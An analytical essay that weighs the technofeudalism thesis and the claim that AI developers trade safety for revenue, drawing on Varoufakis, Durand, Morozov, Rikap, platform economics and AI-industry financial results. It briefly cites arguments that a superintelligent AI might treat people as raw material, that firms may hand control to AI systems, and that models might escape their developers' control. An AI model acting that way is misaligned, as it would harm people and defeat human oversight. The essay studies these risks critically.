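# Technofeudalism and the claim that profit overrides safety in AI development

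## The argument in five premises

Technofeudalism is the thesis that income from controlling digital platforms has replaced market profit as the driving force of the economy. Some critics on the left join it to a second claim, that the companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) put revenue ahead of safety. The second claim concerns choices like those reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to loosen some of the safeguards on its models Mythos and Fable. Its rival OpenAI, also headed for a share sale, limited the release of its new model Astra. Neither choice proves that money was the deciding factor, since a company might loosen a safeguard simply because it was blocking harmless requests.

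The strongest version of the critique begins with the premise that a handful of companies own the data centres, search engines and shopping sites that everyone else has to use, and charge for access. AI strengthens their control over that access. The people who decide how long to test a new model work for these companies or depend on them for computing power. Every extra week of testing costs a measurable amount of money, while the harm from a bad release falls mostly on people outside the company. Safety can suffer even if nobody acts in bad faith, because a manager who cares a great deal about it still answers to investors who want a return and competes with rivals who are not waiting. Customers, judges and legislators could push the other way, but customers find it hard to leave, and laws and rulings come late.

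### The terms

A platform is an online service that connects people with one another or with sellers, on terms that its owner sets. Amazon's shop, YouTube and Uber are platforms. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, rents out computing power from its data centres. An AI company here means a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single firm can fill all three roles, as Google does.

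A safety decision is a choice about testing, delay, release, safeguards or use that lowers the chance of harm but requires a company to give up money or time. Examples include holding a model back for another month of tests and turning away a customer who wants it for weapons. The definition excludes the many things companies do that make a product both safer and easier to sell, and critics do not object to those.

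Profit is what a business has left after paying its costs. Economic rent is any payment to the owner of something scarce above the amount needed to keep it in supply. Suppose a seller lists a bicycle on a shopping platform for $1,000 and the platform takes $400. If $150 would cover the servers, the staff and a normal return on the investment, the other $250 is rent. The platform can charge it because the seller has no other good way to reach the platform's buyers. In an open market, a rival with lower fees would reduce that $250, but the rent can last where the platform controls access to the buyers.

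### The premises

1. Large technology companies earn by controlling access more than by competing.
2. That control extends to AI.
3. Safety costs the developer money or time, while much of the harm from skimping on it falls on other people.
4. When safety and revenue conflict, commercial incentives usually prevail.
5. Customers, courts and laws do not correct this enough.

The conclusion is that companies develop AI for profit at the expense of safety. "At the expense of safety" has to mean that AI is less safe than it would be if the developers bore the harm themselves, because the claim that they do no safety work is plainly false.

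The words "usually" and "enough" allow for exceptions to premise 4, so it can be true even though caution has won in some cases. Anthropic, for example, made a costly safety decision when it refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing that he had ordered every federal agency to drop the company's products, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. If such cases turned out to be about as common as those in which caution lost, premise 4 would be false.

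### Premises 1 and 2: control of access

The first two premises come mainly from two economists. According to American Affairs, Cédric Durand, a French economist, published the first book-length treatment of the thesis in 2020. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, made it famous with *Technofeudalism* in 2023 and restated it for Marxist readers in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, published on ZNetwork in August 2026.

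Varoufakis's argument for premise 1 depends on cloud capital, his term for networked machines that earn money by shaping people's behaviour rather than by making goods for sale. When Amazon's assistant Alexa recommends a bicycle and the customer buys it, Amazon collects up to forty per cent of the price without having helped make the bicycle. Varoufakis calls the whole commission rent, whereas the economist's definition would count only the part above cost and a normal return. He concedes in the ZNetwork essay that separating profits from rents in practice has always been hard and is now harder. Premise 1 is a claim about where most of the money comes from, so it depends on a quantity that its leading defender says is hard to measure.

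His case is stronger on why people stay on platforms. He argues that a business that gets as little as a tenth of its revenue through Google finds leaving too expensive, and Google can then lower its search ranking and charge it to regain its position. Each review or rating that ordinary users earn also makes leaving harder, because they would lose it by moving. Economists of all persuasions would recognise this as lock-in, which they can explain without a theory of feudalism.

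Neither writer thinks feudalism has literally returned. Varoufakis describes the big technology firms as capitalist enterprises, as ruthlessly driven as Ford once was. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, treats the idea of a literal return as absurd but keeps the term because he sees similarities to feudalism: relations of dependence, a blurred line between economic and political power, and a tendency to grow by taking control of more territory.

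The critic Evgeny Morozov thinks the digital giants are ordinary capitalist firms. He points out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to put $320 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, that they fight price wars over AI services, and that they sell other businesses equipment for production, much as Siemens sells industrial machinery. Durand replies that feudal lords also outspent one another, on fortifications and feasts, and that private investment and productivity growth across the rich economies have been weak while the digital giants expanded. The comparison is fair, since heavy spending does not by itself show what kind of contest the spending is for. The figures on stagnation support him less, because he lists inequality, finance and government policy among the other causes, and a sluggish economy does not show whether Amazon's income is rent.

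Premise 2 applies the argument to AI and has two parts, the first of which is about supply. Varoufakis (2026) argues in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that anyone who wants to build serious AI needs the infrastructure of a few giant cloud providers, and that this gives those providers great influence over the pace, cost and direction of the technology. The sums involved make this dependence easy to believe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

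The other part of premise 2 is a forecast about users. Varoufakis expects AI assistants to remember years of a person's wishes and disappointments, so that switching to a competitor's will feel more like a divorce than like changing shops.

He classes a ChatGPT subscription as a commodity, like a newspaper subscription or car insurance. He thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how fragile that business is by offering a comparable service for free, and that firms that keep selling AI this way will have to switch to collecting rents or go under. This classification is awkward for his account because it makes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose safety decisions matter most, capitalist rather than technofeudal firms for now, while the firms collecting rents are their suppliers and some of their rivals.

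### Premises 3 to 5: safety and money

Premise 3 describes what economists call an externality, which is harm that the maker of a product doesn't pay for. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales and prevent, on average, $500 million of harm, of which the developer would otherwise bear only $50 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain from the delay, but the developer would lose $50 million.

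Those figures are invented, but Anthropic has described a similar risk to its own investors. According to Nolan, its prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. A company can't lose more than it has, so others bear any damage beyond that. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the same filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to warn people who might buy the shares, so it would be unfair to read this as bad faith. But his complaint does show that the law currently makes a company account for risks to its investors rather than to the public.

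*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives the conflict with safety from the economic system as a whole. The paper comes from post-growth economics, whose proponents think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. It starts from what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to behave in line with human intentions and values, and applies the same test to the economy. Humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which the authors think development is safe, while billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy with that record is not aligned with human wellbeing, so nobody should expect the AI developed inside it to be.

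The argument moves from there to unsafe AI partly through the companies' incentives. O'Neill and colleagues describe Google and OpenAI as locked in an arms race for profits, data and market dominance, and they conclude that the incentives behind AI development, "competition, profit, speed", conflict with safety, ethics and sustainability. This is a short version of premise 4, and it is mostly assertion. They examine no case in which a company chose profit over safety, so they give a reason to expect this pattern but don't show that it occurs.

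O'Neill and colleagues also see a danger in the AI's own goals. They write that developing very advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as raw material. This part of the argument is much weaker. A company's goals are separate from what its product is trained to do, although they are more closely connected for AI because a developer can train a model towards a commercial target, such as keeping users in conversation. The argument still needs a specific account of how training would give a model its developer's goal of growth, and they don't supply one.

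Given this diagnosis, they would turn the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership, cap the energy that data centres use, and favour specialised tools over systems that act on their own. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Converting a single laboratory would remove its profit motive but would not end the race, which the international institution is meant to address.

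Many people in and around the AI industry accept something like premise 4 without any interest in post-growth economics. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, told a newspaper that the work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most capable models on its own and wants any such restraint to bind the whole industry. Both reports point to racing, in which a company goes faster or tests less than it would if its rivals had to keep to the same pace.

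Anthropic's answer is that it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty is real, but it does not settle which interests prevail when they conflict. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes the right test, which is whether the authority to pause a release remains after the company misses a revenue target.

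Some of the most developed reasoning for premise 5 comes from AI safety researchers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms which insist on strict human oversight of their AI will fall behind firms that hand over control, that the technology may develop faster than regulators can respond, and that companies will spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. The paper is about AI slowly replacing people across the economy, culture and government, not about rushed product launches, but the mechanism applies well enough to both. If the companies that profit from weak rules also gain the means to keep them weak, there is no reason to assume that the law will catch up by itself.

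### If premise 1 is false

Premises 3 to 5 are unaffected if Morozov is right that Amazon and Google are ordinary competitors whose commissions are ordinary prices. Small tanneries that compete fiercely and earn no rent can still poison a river, because the people downstream are not their customers. Competition even makes it harder for any one tannery to stop, since a tannery that pays to clean its water has to charge more for its leather. Much of the debate over technofeudalism is about whether "feudal" is the right word, and the answer does not determine whether the safety claim is true.

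Premises 1 and 2 don't lead to the conclusion by themselves either, since a landlord with a secure income can afford to be careful. But they can strengthen premise 5, because locked-in customers can't punish a careless supplier by leaving, and a company with large rents has more to spend on lobbying.

They are harder to reconcile with premise 4. Premise 1 describes companies sheltered from competition, while the usual explanation of premise 4 is that competition drives companies to cut corners. Varoufakis offers a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing market competition, which works through price and quality, from the kind of rivalry in which medieval lords poached one another's peasants. He argues that platforms fight to capture users and then lock them in, so a company might be safe from price-cutting and still be desperate to avoid losing users to a rival platform.

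This may be the best version of the combined argument, but it changes what the argument predicts. If rivalry is what puts pressure on safety, a company that has won its territory should have room to be more careful, and the danger should be greatest while the territory is still in dispute. The territory in AI looks disputed at the moment. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and Astra was impressive.

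## Cloud capital and cloud rent

Varoufakis wrote *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* largely to answer other Marxists, who had told him that Amazon and Google are ordinary capitalist firms. He opens by denying claims that critics often attribute to him: that feudalism has returned, that rent is new, and that data is the new land.

Varoufakis points out that capitalism has always included rent. In the early nineteenth century, the British economist David Ricardo worried that landowners would take a growing share of what everyone else produced. Ford and General Electric later earned monopoly rents by restricting output and using advertising to increase demand, and finance added more rents from the 1970s. A rise in rent would therefore not be enough to show that capitalism has ended, so Varoufakis needs to identify something that Ford did not have.

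Some writers call data the new land because they think technology companies have fenced off people's personal information, much as landlords once fenced off common fields. Varoufakis objects that a parliament could end this supposed new order by giving everyone full property rights over their own data. He concludes that a change one law could undo was never much of a change. By that reasoning, French feudalism was never significant either, yet it was real until the National Assembly abolished feudal privileges by decree in August 1789.

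### Machines that modify behaviour

Varoufakis thinks cloud capital is a new type of machine. Marxists call a thing made for sale a commodity, and a loom or a tractor is capital because it helps to make commodities. Varoufakis accepts that much of what technology companies do fits this pattern. When Amazon Web Services rents out server space, or YouTube charges for a film, the servers are capital in the same way as the loom. But Google doesn't sell its search results to the people who search, and Amazon doesn't sell Alexa's recommendations. He argues that in those cases the machines are cloud capital because they give their owner power to change what people do, rather than making a commodity.

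Varoufakis distinguishes assistants such as Alexa from television, which looks like a counterexample because broadcasters gave away football matches and sold the viewers' attention to burger chains. He argues that a broadcast runs one way and shows everyone the same thing, while an assistant deals with one person at a time. Its owner learns from each request, the advice improves, and the user comes to trust it and eventually accepts a recommendation to buy something.

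Varoufakis does not measure that last step, which matters most. People who buy the recommended bicycle might have chosen it anyway. Henry Snow, reviewing the book in Jacobin (*We're Still Living Under Capitalism, Not "Techno-Feudalism"*, 2023), objected that Alexa had been a multibillion-dollar write-off for Amazon. Varoufakis calls the loss an accounting mirage. He says Amazon sells the devices below cost and earns rents through them that its accountants cannot credit to Alexa. Printer makers similarly sell cheap printers and expensive ink. But they can point to the income from the ink, whereas on Varoufakis's account neither a profit nor a loss on Alexa would count against the theory.

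He also argues that Amazon's shop is not a market, for the same reason that Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry, was not one. Gosplan matched millions of buyers and sellers from the top, at prices it directed. In a real market, even one with a single seller, buyers can at least find and talk to one another. On Amazon, nobody meets anyone unless the algorithm matches them, and he calls a platform of this kind a cloud fief. The comparison describes Amazon's control over who sees what well, but it is weak on prices and production, because the independent sellers on Amazon mostly set their own prices and decide what to make, which Soviet factories could not do.

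He has a better example on prices in Instacart, a grocery-delivery company whose software many American shops use. He argues that Instacart adjusts prices to each customer's past behaviour, so nobody can compare them between people, shops or times of day. Shops then have little reason to cut prices, because their customers can't compare them.

### The platform's commission and the shop's margin

In the earlier example, a platform keeps $400 from the sale of a $1,000 bicycle. How much of that is rent depends on what services the platform provides. If delivery, payment and advertising cost it $300, including a normal return, the rent is $100. If it only lists the bicycle, at a cost of $20, the rent is $380. The commission is 40 per cent in both cases, so nobody can work out the rent from the commission alone.

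Varoufakis counts the whole $400 as cloud rent because he models cloud rent on what Marx called absolute rent, which a landowner collects just for permission to use the land. That model fits whatever part of the commission a seller pays just to be on the platform, but not the part that covers delivery. Marx treated moving goods to the buyer as part of producing them, so even a strict Marxist should subtract the cost of delivery from the $400.

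A bicycle shop that pays the manufacturer $600 and charges $1,000 has a $400 margin, equal to the platform's commission. It has to cover premises, staff and advertising from that margin. The shop also loses money if nobody wants the bicycle it has bought, whereas the platform leaves that risk with the seller.

What happens to the last $100 matters more. The technology writer Doctorow (2023), in *Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig*, quotes the line that the distinction rests on: "Profit is vulnerable to market competition, rent is not." A shop has to match a new rival across the road that gets by on $320. But sellers will stay on their current platform for as long as the buyers do, even if another platform charges $320.

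This does separate Amazon from a bicycle shop, but it isn't unique to the internet. The owner of the only shopping centre in a town can overcharge the shops inside for the same reason, and "capitalism" seems a good enough word for that.

### Unpaid work and the cost of leaving

According to Varoufakis, the buyers stay partly because of work they have done themselves. In an earlier interview with New Left Review, he contrasted Meta with James Watt, who had to pay the workers who built his steam engines. Much of Instagram's value comes from users who post and comment without pay, whom Varoufakis calls cloud serfs. Their posts add to what Meta controls and make it harder for them to leave. In the August 2026 essay, he adds that this unpaid work is why technology companies spend so little of their revenue on wages. Some users do earn money, but he regards successful influencers as recruiters,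 paid because they bring in more people who work for free.

Paid workers can get caught in a similar way. In his account, Uber's software offers a reluctant driver better fares until the driver relies on the income and has good ratings. Many drivers then borrow to buy a better car. Once they have repayments to make, the software lowers its offers, and lowers them again in the days before an instalment is due. He gives no figures on how common this is. The charge is more specific than the general complaint that people find apps hard to quit, and the practice is a nasty one if it happens often.

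Snow replied that users are not serfs because they can leave platforms and do so all the time. Varoufakis calls this formal freedom, the kind a worker has when the alternative to a bad job is no job. His argument is reasonable for Uber drivers with car loans but less convincing for someone who scrolls through videos in the evening, and he never says what would count as being free to leave.

A fairer test is whether many people leave when something better comes along, and sometimes they do. Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, notes that MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook overtook it. MySpace users left even though they too had built up profiles and lists of friends.

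### The cycle of profit and cloud rent

Varoufakis also has a mathematical model of what cloud capital does to the economy. He divides the economy into a productive part, which makes goods and earns profit, and a technofeudal part, which makes no commodities and takes cloud rent out of what the productive part earns. Let π be the rate of profit in production. Let ρ be the rate of cloud rent, meaning total cloud rents divided by what the technofeudal part spends on machines and wages. Each rate has a threshold, π\* and ρ\*, and two equations link them:

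dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ\*)

dρ/dt = β(π\* − π)

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the speed of the response. In the first equation, profit rises whenever cloud rent is above its threshold. He argues that owners respond to high rents by turning productive capital into cloud capital, and the capital left in production then earns more. In the second, cloud rent falls whenever profit is above its threshold because, he argues, too much cloud capital has by then drained so much spending from the economy that less is left to take. Together the equations produce four phases.

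| Phase | Rate of cloud rent | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below threshold, rising | below threshold, falling |
| 2 | above threshold, rising | below threshold, rising |
| 3 | above threshold, falling | above threshold, rising |
| 4 | below threshold, falling | above threshold, falling |

After phase 4 the cycle starts again. Varoufakis compares it to the relation between predator and prey, with cloud capital as the predator, but his equations reverse the roles. A fox population grows when rabbits are plentiful, and the rabbits decline when there are many foxes. In his model, profit grows when cloud rent is plentiful, and cloud rent declines when profit is high, so profit is the predator. He seems to have partly noticed the problem. In one sentence of his appendix, profit falls when cloud rent passes its threshold, which fits the story of a parasite better, but in the next lines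 and the equation it rises.

The model does not lead to a collapse on its own, either. Combining the two equations gives d²π/dt² = −αβ(π − π\*), which also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, so profit and cloud rent oscillate forever around fixed levels. To get the "doom loop" he predicts, in which both sink towards zero, he has to add that the two thresholds fall over time. He derives this from the claim that unpaid users will keep replacing paid staff. The prediction depends entirely on that claim, which he doesn't test. He also gives no values for α and β, and he accepts that the model cannot predict when anything will happen.

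### Durand's toll and Dean's conquest

Durand reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He uses the historian Guy Bois's definition of feudalism as small individual production plus a levy that lords extracted by political force. Durand thinks the levy has returned but small individual production plainly has not, since people have never depended so heavily on one another's work. In his view, people gain access to other things through Google and Amazon more than they consume the services themselves, so the income from controlling this access is closer to a road toll than to a price.

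Durand gives knowledge and data a much bigger role than Varoufakis does. A company that sees how millions of people behave can predict and steer what they do, and Durand thinks the largest firms invest mainly to gain this kind of control. That is what he means by predation. He also pays more attention to politics. His December 2025 article points to executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a military body while keeping their jobs, and to plans by Amazon and Walmart for their own currencies.

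He is the more cautious of the two about whether capitalism is over. In 2022 he called the answer empirically uncertain and said the system will have changed once this kind of appropriation exceeds ordinary capitalist exploitation. He admitted that nobody yet had adequate statistics to test the mechanisms he described.

The American political theorist Jodi Dean focuses less on technology than on how platforms use capital. *Same as it ever was*, her reply to Morozov in New Left Review, describes platforms that insert themselves between people who used to deal with each other directly, such as drivers and passengers. They do this mostly with investors' money, which covers years of losses while the platform subsidises both sides. Local competitors go under, and the platform then raises its fees. Dean calls capital used this way a weapon of conquest. But the practice, which economists call predatory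 pricing, is weak evidence for a new economic system, because critics accused Standard Oil of it more than a century ago.

Dean's argument about law is more distinctive. Companies write private rules through compulsory arbitration and confidentiality agreements, and she compares this with the way medieval lords held both economic power and legal authority over peasants. She calls the result neofeudalism. She starts with a growing class of servants who drive, clean and deliver, and who must pay a platform to reach customers, whereas Varoufakis starts with a user talking to Alexa.

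### Morozov's objections

Morozov has argued since 2022 that none of this needs a new name. He asked why Alphabet and Amazon spend tens of billions of dollars on research if the technology giants are lazy landlords. He argued that capitalism has always taken things by force as well as by trade, from colonial conquest onwards, so finding coercion in the digital economy doesn't show that capitalism is turning into something else. Durand reports Morozov's worry that blaming feudalism would make capitalism look better than it is.

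The point about research does little to weaken Varoufakis's argument, since he says that cloud capital requires enormous investment and that nobody earns these rents passively. Morozov's argument about Google is harder for him to answer. Morozov treats search results as the company's product, made with expensive machinery like any other. Varoufakis replies that they can't be commodities because Google doesn't sell them. But Google sells advertising space next to them, and Durand accepts that this indirectly turns its services into commodities. A newspaper that gives away copies and makes its money from advertisements is a capitalist business, and it is hard to see why Google would be different.

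In August 2025 Morozov added the planned spending on AI, the price wars over AI services and the sale of computing to other businesses. The sale of computing is the simplest of these, because Varoufakis agrees that renting out servers is ordinary capitalism. The price wars count against the view that rent protects a company from competition, at least in the markets where they are happening.

Durand answered in December 2025 by looking at whole economies instead of individual companies. Net private investment, which is new equipment and buildings minus wear and tear, fell steeply in the euro area, Britain and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered. Growth in output per hour of work has been slowing since the mid-1990s. He argues that this is because other businesses pay the digital giants so much that investing has become less worthwhile.

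The timing does not support Durand's argument. In the mid-1990s Google did not exist and Amazon was a new online bookshop. The fall in investment came with a banking crisis, which is enough to explain how it began. His 2022 article used a longer series, in which investment in the rich countries of the OECD declines as a share of GDP from the early 1970s, long before these platforms existed. Platforms might still have made a long slump worse, but to show that, he would need to compare businesses that pay them high fees with businesses that pay little or nothing. If platform fees hold investment back, it should have fallen further among hotels and small retailers than among cement makers. Durand doesn't make this comparison, and his recent investment series ends in 2024, before the $320 billion that Morozov discussed.

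Durand's figures on profits fit the timing better. In the United States, profits at the 90th percentile of companies were 2.1 times the median in the 1970s and more than six times the median by 2017, with most of the rise after 2000. But he also reports that the gap disappears when the companies' financial and intangible assets are included. He thinks this shows firms hoarding cash and buying up others instead of producing. It could also mean that the most profitable companies own a lot of software and patents and earn a fairly normal return on them.

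The two men also disagree about whether the owners of the big platforms are using the state or the state is using them. In *How Big Tech Became Part of the State*, Morozov and Durand (2025) debated how to interpret Donald Trump's inauguration, where Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai stood close to the new president. Perhaps the owners had merged with the state and would use it to protect their rents, or perhaps they had come to show deference to a government that found them useful for American power abroad. If they were showing deference, the state was the stronger party, and the comparison with lords who divided up a weak king's powers does not work very well.

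### Monopolies of knowledge

The economist Cecilia Rikap shares Durand's interest in who controls knowledge but still calls the system capitalism. Normally a company that invents something earns extra profit until others copy it. In *Capitalism as Usual?* (2023), Rikap argues that the digital giants have found a way to keep competitors from catching up. Machine-learning systems improve as they process more data, whereas machines usually wear out with use. A business that rents such software from a cloud provider can't see how it works, but helps improve it for the provider by using it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 65 per cent of the cloud market when she wrote.

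Rikap's main case is Microsoft. Between 2012 and 2021, its staff co-wrote scientific papers with people from 4,516 other organisations, including 473 with which they published at least ten times. Yet Microsoft shared almost no patents with these organisations. The University of Washington co-owned two, the most of any university. Rikap found something similar in open-source software. In 2018, one of Microsoft's most popular open-source projects, a code editor, had 19,000 contributors, of whom only 7,700 were registered as Microsoft employees.

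This is much firmer evidence than anything Varoufakis offers about Alexa. It shows a company drawing on a great deal of outsiders' work and keeping most of the legal rights. It is less clear whether this amounts to a monopoly of knowledge, since anyone can read the papers, and Rikap herself says that patents in this industry are out of date by the time other firms read them.

DeepSeek is also a problem for Rikap's claim that the concentration of data and computing is a nearly insurmountable barrier, because such a barrier should have kept a start-up from matching ChatGPT. Her argument holds up better for the cloud providers, since a start-up still has to run its model on somebody's machines. She has since moved in that direction with *The Rulers* (Rikap, 2026), which draws on 112 interviews and describes even Disney, Nike and Walmart as dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for their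 AI.

Andrea Komlosy, an Austrian historian, reviewed the German translation of Varoufakis's book for the magazine Surplus in November 2026. Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, takes a position close to Morozov's, judging the diagnosis strong but the term wrong. She objects that there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. Varoufakis could reply that he has never denied either, but her objection is a useful reminder that someone builds the data centres, sells the chips and electricity, and earns an ordinary profit on them before anybody can collect cloud rent.

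### Free services, two-sided markets and temporary monopoly

Economists outside the Marxist tradition would start with what users get for free. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans whether they would give up a service for a given sum. In 2017 the median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $322 to go without social media. Most paid nothing for any of these. If the figures are even roughly right, users receive far more from the platforms than the word "serf" suggests.

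These figures only partly answer Varoufakis, however. The $17,530 is for all search engines together, so it doesn't measure how much worse off people would be with Google's nearest rival. A large sum can also be a sign of lock-in as well as enjoyment.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) studied American university students' use of TikTok. The students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone, themselves included, to leave together. Many used TikTok mainly because the others did. This supports Varoufakis's view that users stay because they are trapped, though the study attributes the trap to their friends' presence, while he emphasizes the work they have accumulated on the platform.

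Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole gave the standard explanation of platform fees in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003). A platform has to attract two groups at once, and each group comes for the other, so it makes sense to charge little or nothing to the group that is harder to attract and recover the money from the other. If a shopping site charged buyers $20 to enter, many would stay away, and the sellers would lose out too. So part of the $400 on the bicycle pays for things that buyers get free, such as search and reviews. This explains, without a theory of feudalism, why the seller pays the fee. It doesn't explain why the fee is $400 instead of $320, since a monopoly would also charge mainly the sellers.

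One argument for allowing some rent comes from the Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that companies would not pay for expensive research without the hope of a monopoly. He was not worried about monopolists' power, because he expected them to grow complacent and lose their position to the next inventor. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) describes this as a fantasy that served to justify big business.

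William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value their innovations brought to society. On that estimate, companies could keep several times that share and still leave most of the benefit to everyone else.

But Nordhaus's period ends as the large platforms were getting started, and Schumpeter's defence depends on the monopoly being temporary. MySpace lost its lead within a few years, but the investor Peter Thiel, whom Rikap quotes, wrote in 2014 that Google had not competed in search since the early 2000s. He meant this as praise. A lead that long is starting to look less like a reward for an invention and more like what Varoufakis describes, even if "monopoly" would be an adequate word for it.

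### Two uses of AI

Varoufakis treats AI like Amazon's servers. Amazon earns profit when it rents them out and cloud rent when it uses them to sell other companies' products. In his account, the subscriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell are ordinary commodities, like rented servers. But Amazon and Google can also put AI into their assistants and recommendation systems, so that people depend more on these systems and the companies can charge sellers more to reach those people.

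Varoufakis expects this second use to win, partly because of cheap competition from DeepSeek. He also argues that the cost of building the models grows much faster than subscription income, and that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta can cover it with rents they already collect. He supports this forecast about revenues and losses with very little accounting. His claim that people will come to depend on AI assistants is also a forecast.

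Neither claim is about catastrophic risk. Varoufakis writes about serious harm, including the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, and he thinks technofeudalism is heading for collapse, but the collapse he describes comes from falling profits and rents. He doesn't discuss an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon, one that its developers can't control, or how long a company should test a model before releasing it.

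Those dangers don't follow from cloud rent without much more argument. A company that makes money from its users' dependence has a reason to make its assistant hard to leave. It has no obvious reason to skip a test for dangerous abilities and may have a reason to run one, because a disaster would scare off people it hopes to earn from for decades. A company selling subscriptions with DeepSeek close behind has more reason to hurry. Even then, someone would have to show that hurrying makes a disaster more likely and that the company would not bear most of the losses itself.

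## Who earns what in the AI industry

When a bank pays Anthropic to help write its software, Anthropic spends much of the money on computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, which spend heavily on Nvidia's chips. If premise 2 is right and control of access extends to AI, some company in this chain should be earning income that competition doesn't erode.

Such an income would leave three signs: prices stay well above cost, customers lose a lot by leaving, and something other than a better product keeps competitors out. Any one sign can have an innocent explanation. A new drug may sell for far more than it costs to make because the company has to recover its research spending, and office staff who have all been trained on one accounting program will hate changing it even if it is cheap.

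The latest quarterly results, which come from published accounts for Nvidia and Anthropic and from press reports for OpenAI, are very uneven.

| Company | Sells | Revenue | Operating result | Result as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67% |
| Anthropic | models | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | −3% |
| OpenAI | models | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | −109% |

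The large cloud providers are missing because they don't publish a separate profit for AI computing.

### Chips

Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. After paying for the chips and systems it sold, Nvidia kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue, slightly more than a year earlier, even though its sales had doubled. The company expects this share to fall to 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, according to Secwatch's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing.

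The need to recover research costs doesn't explain much of this profit. The $77.5 billion is what remained after Nvidia paid for the quarter's research and salaries, and its operating expenses used to be lower. Some of the profit is a reward for a risky bet that paid off, but Nvidia would probably keep making chips if it earned half as much.

The other two signs are weaker. Leaving Nvidia is hard for a small company whose programmers have written everything for Nvidia's software. It is easier for the biggest customers, and Anthropic already runs many of its models on chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Nvidia has also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. This could make entry harder by leaving rivals short of parts, or it could just be a normal response to a doubling of orders. Market share doesn't settle the matter either, because a count of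 chips sold would leave out the ones Google and Amazon make, which are largely for their own data centres.

Nvidia probably collects a lot of rent, but it doesn't fit Varoufakis's theory well. It makes and sells a product, so by his classification it is a capitalist manufacturer. More than half of its revenue, $60.1 billion, came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. These include the supposed lords of the cloud, who are themselves paying Nvidia's monopoly price.

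### Cloud computing

There is a good case that cloud providers collect rent from ordinary business customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services. Both had earned more than their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year, partly because they were charged fees for moving data out. Amazon's accounts show that its cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 per cent.

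AI companies are in a stronger position than those customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and has further deals with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. A company with this many suppliers can make them compete for its business. New providers are also entering the market, which takes a great deal of money, electricity and chips but doesn't require Amazon's permission. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers, a group that includes specialist AI clouds, almost tripled in a year to $47.5 billion.

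Even so, computing prices are currently high. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing that it rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing as saying that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Economists would call part of that premium economic rent, since the machines would exist without it. But the premium looks like the result of a temporary shortage, and it should shrink as companies finish building more data centres.

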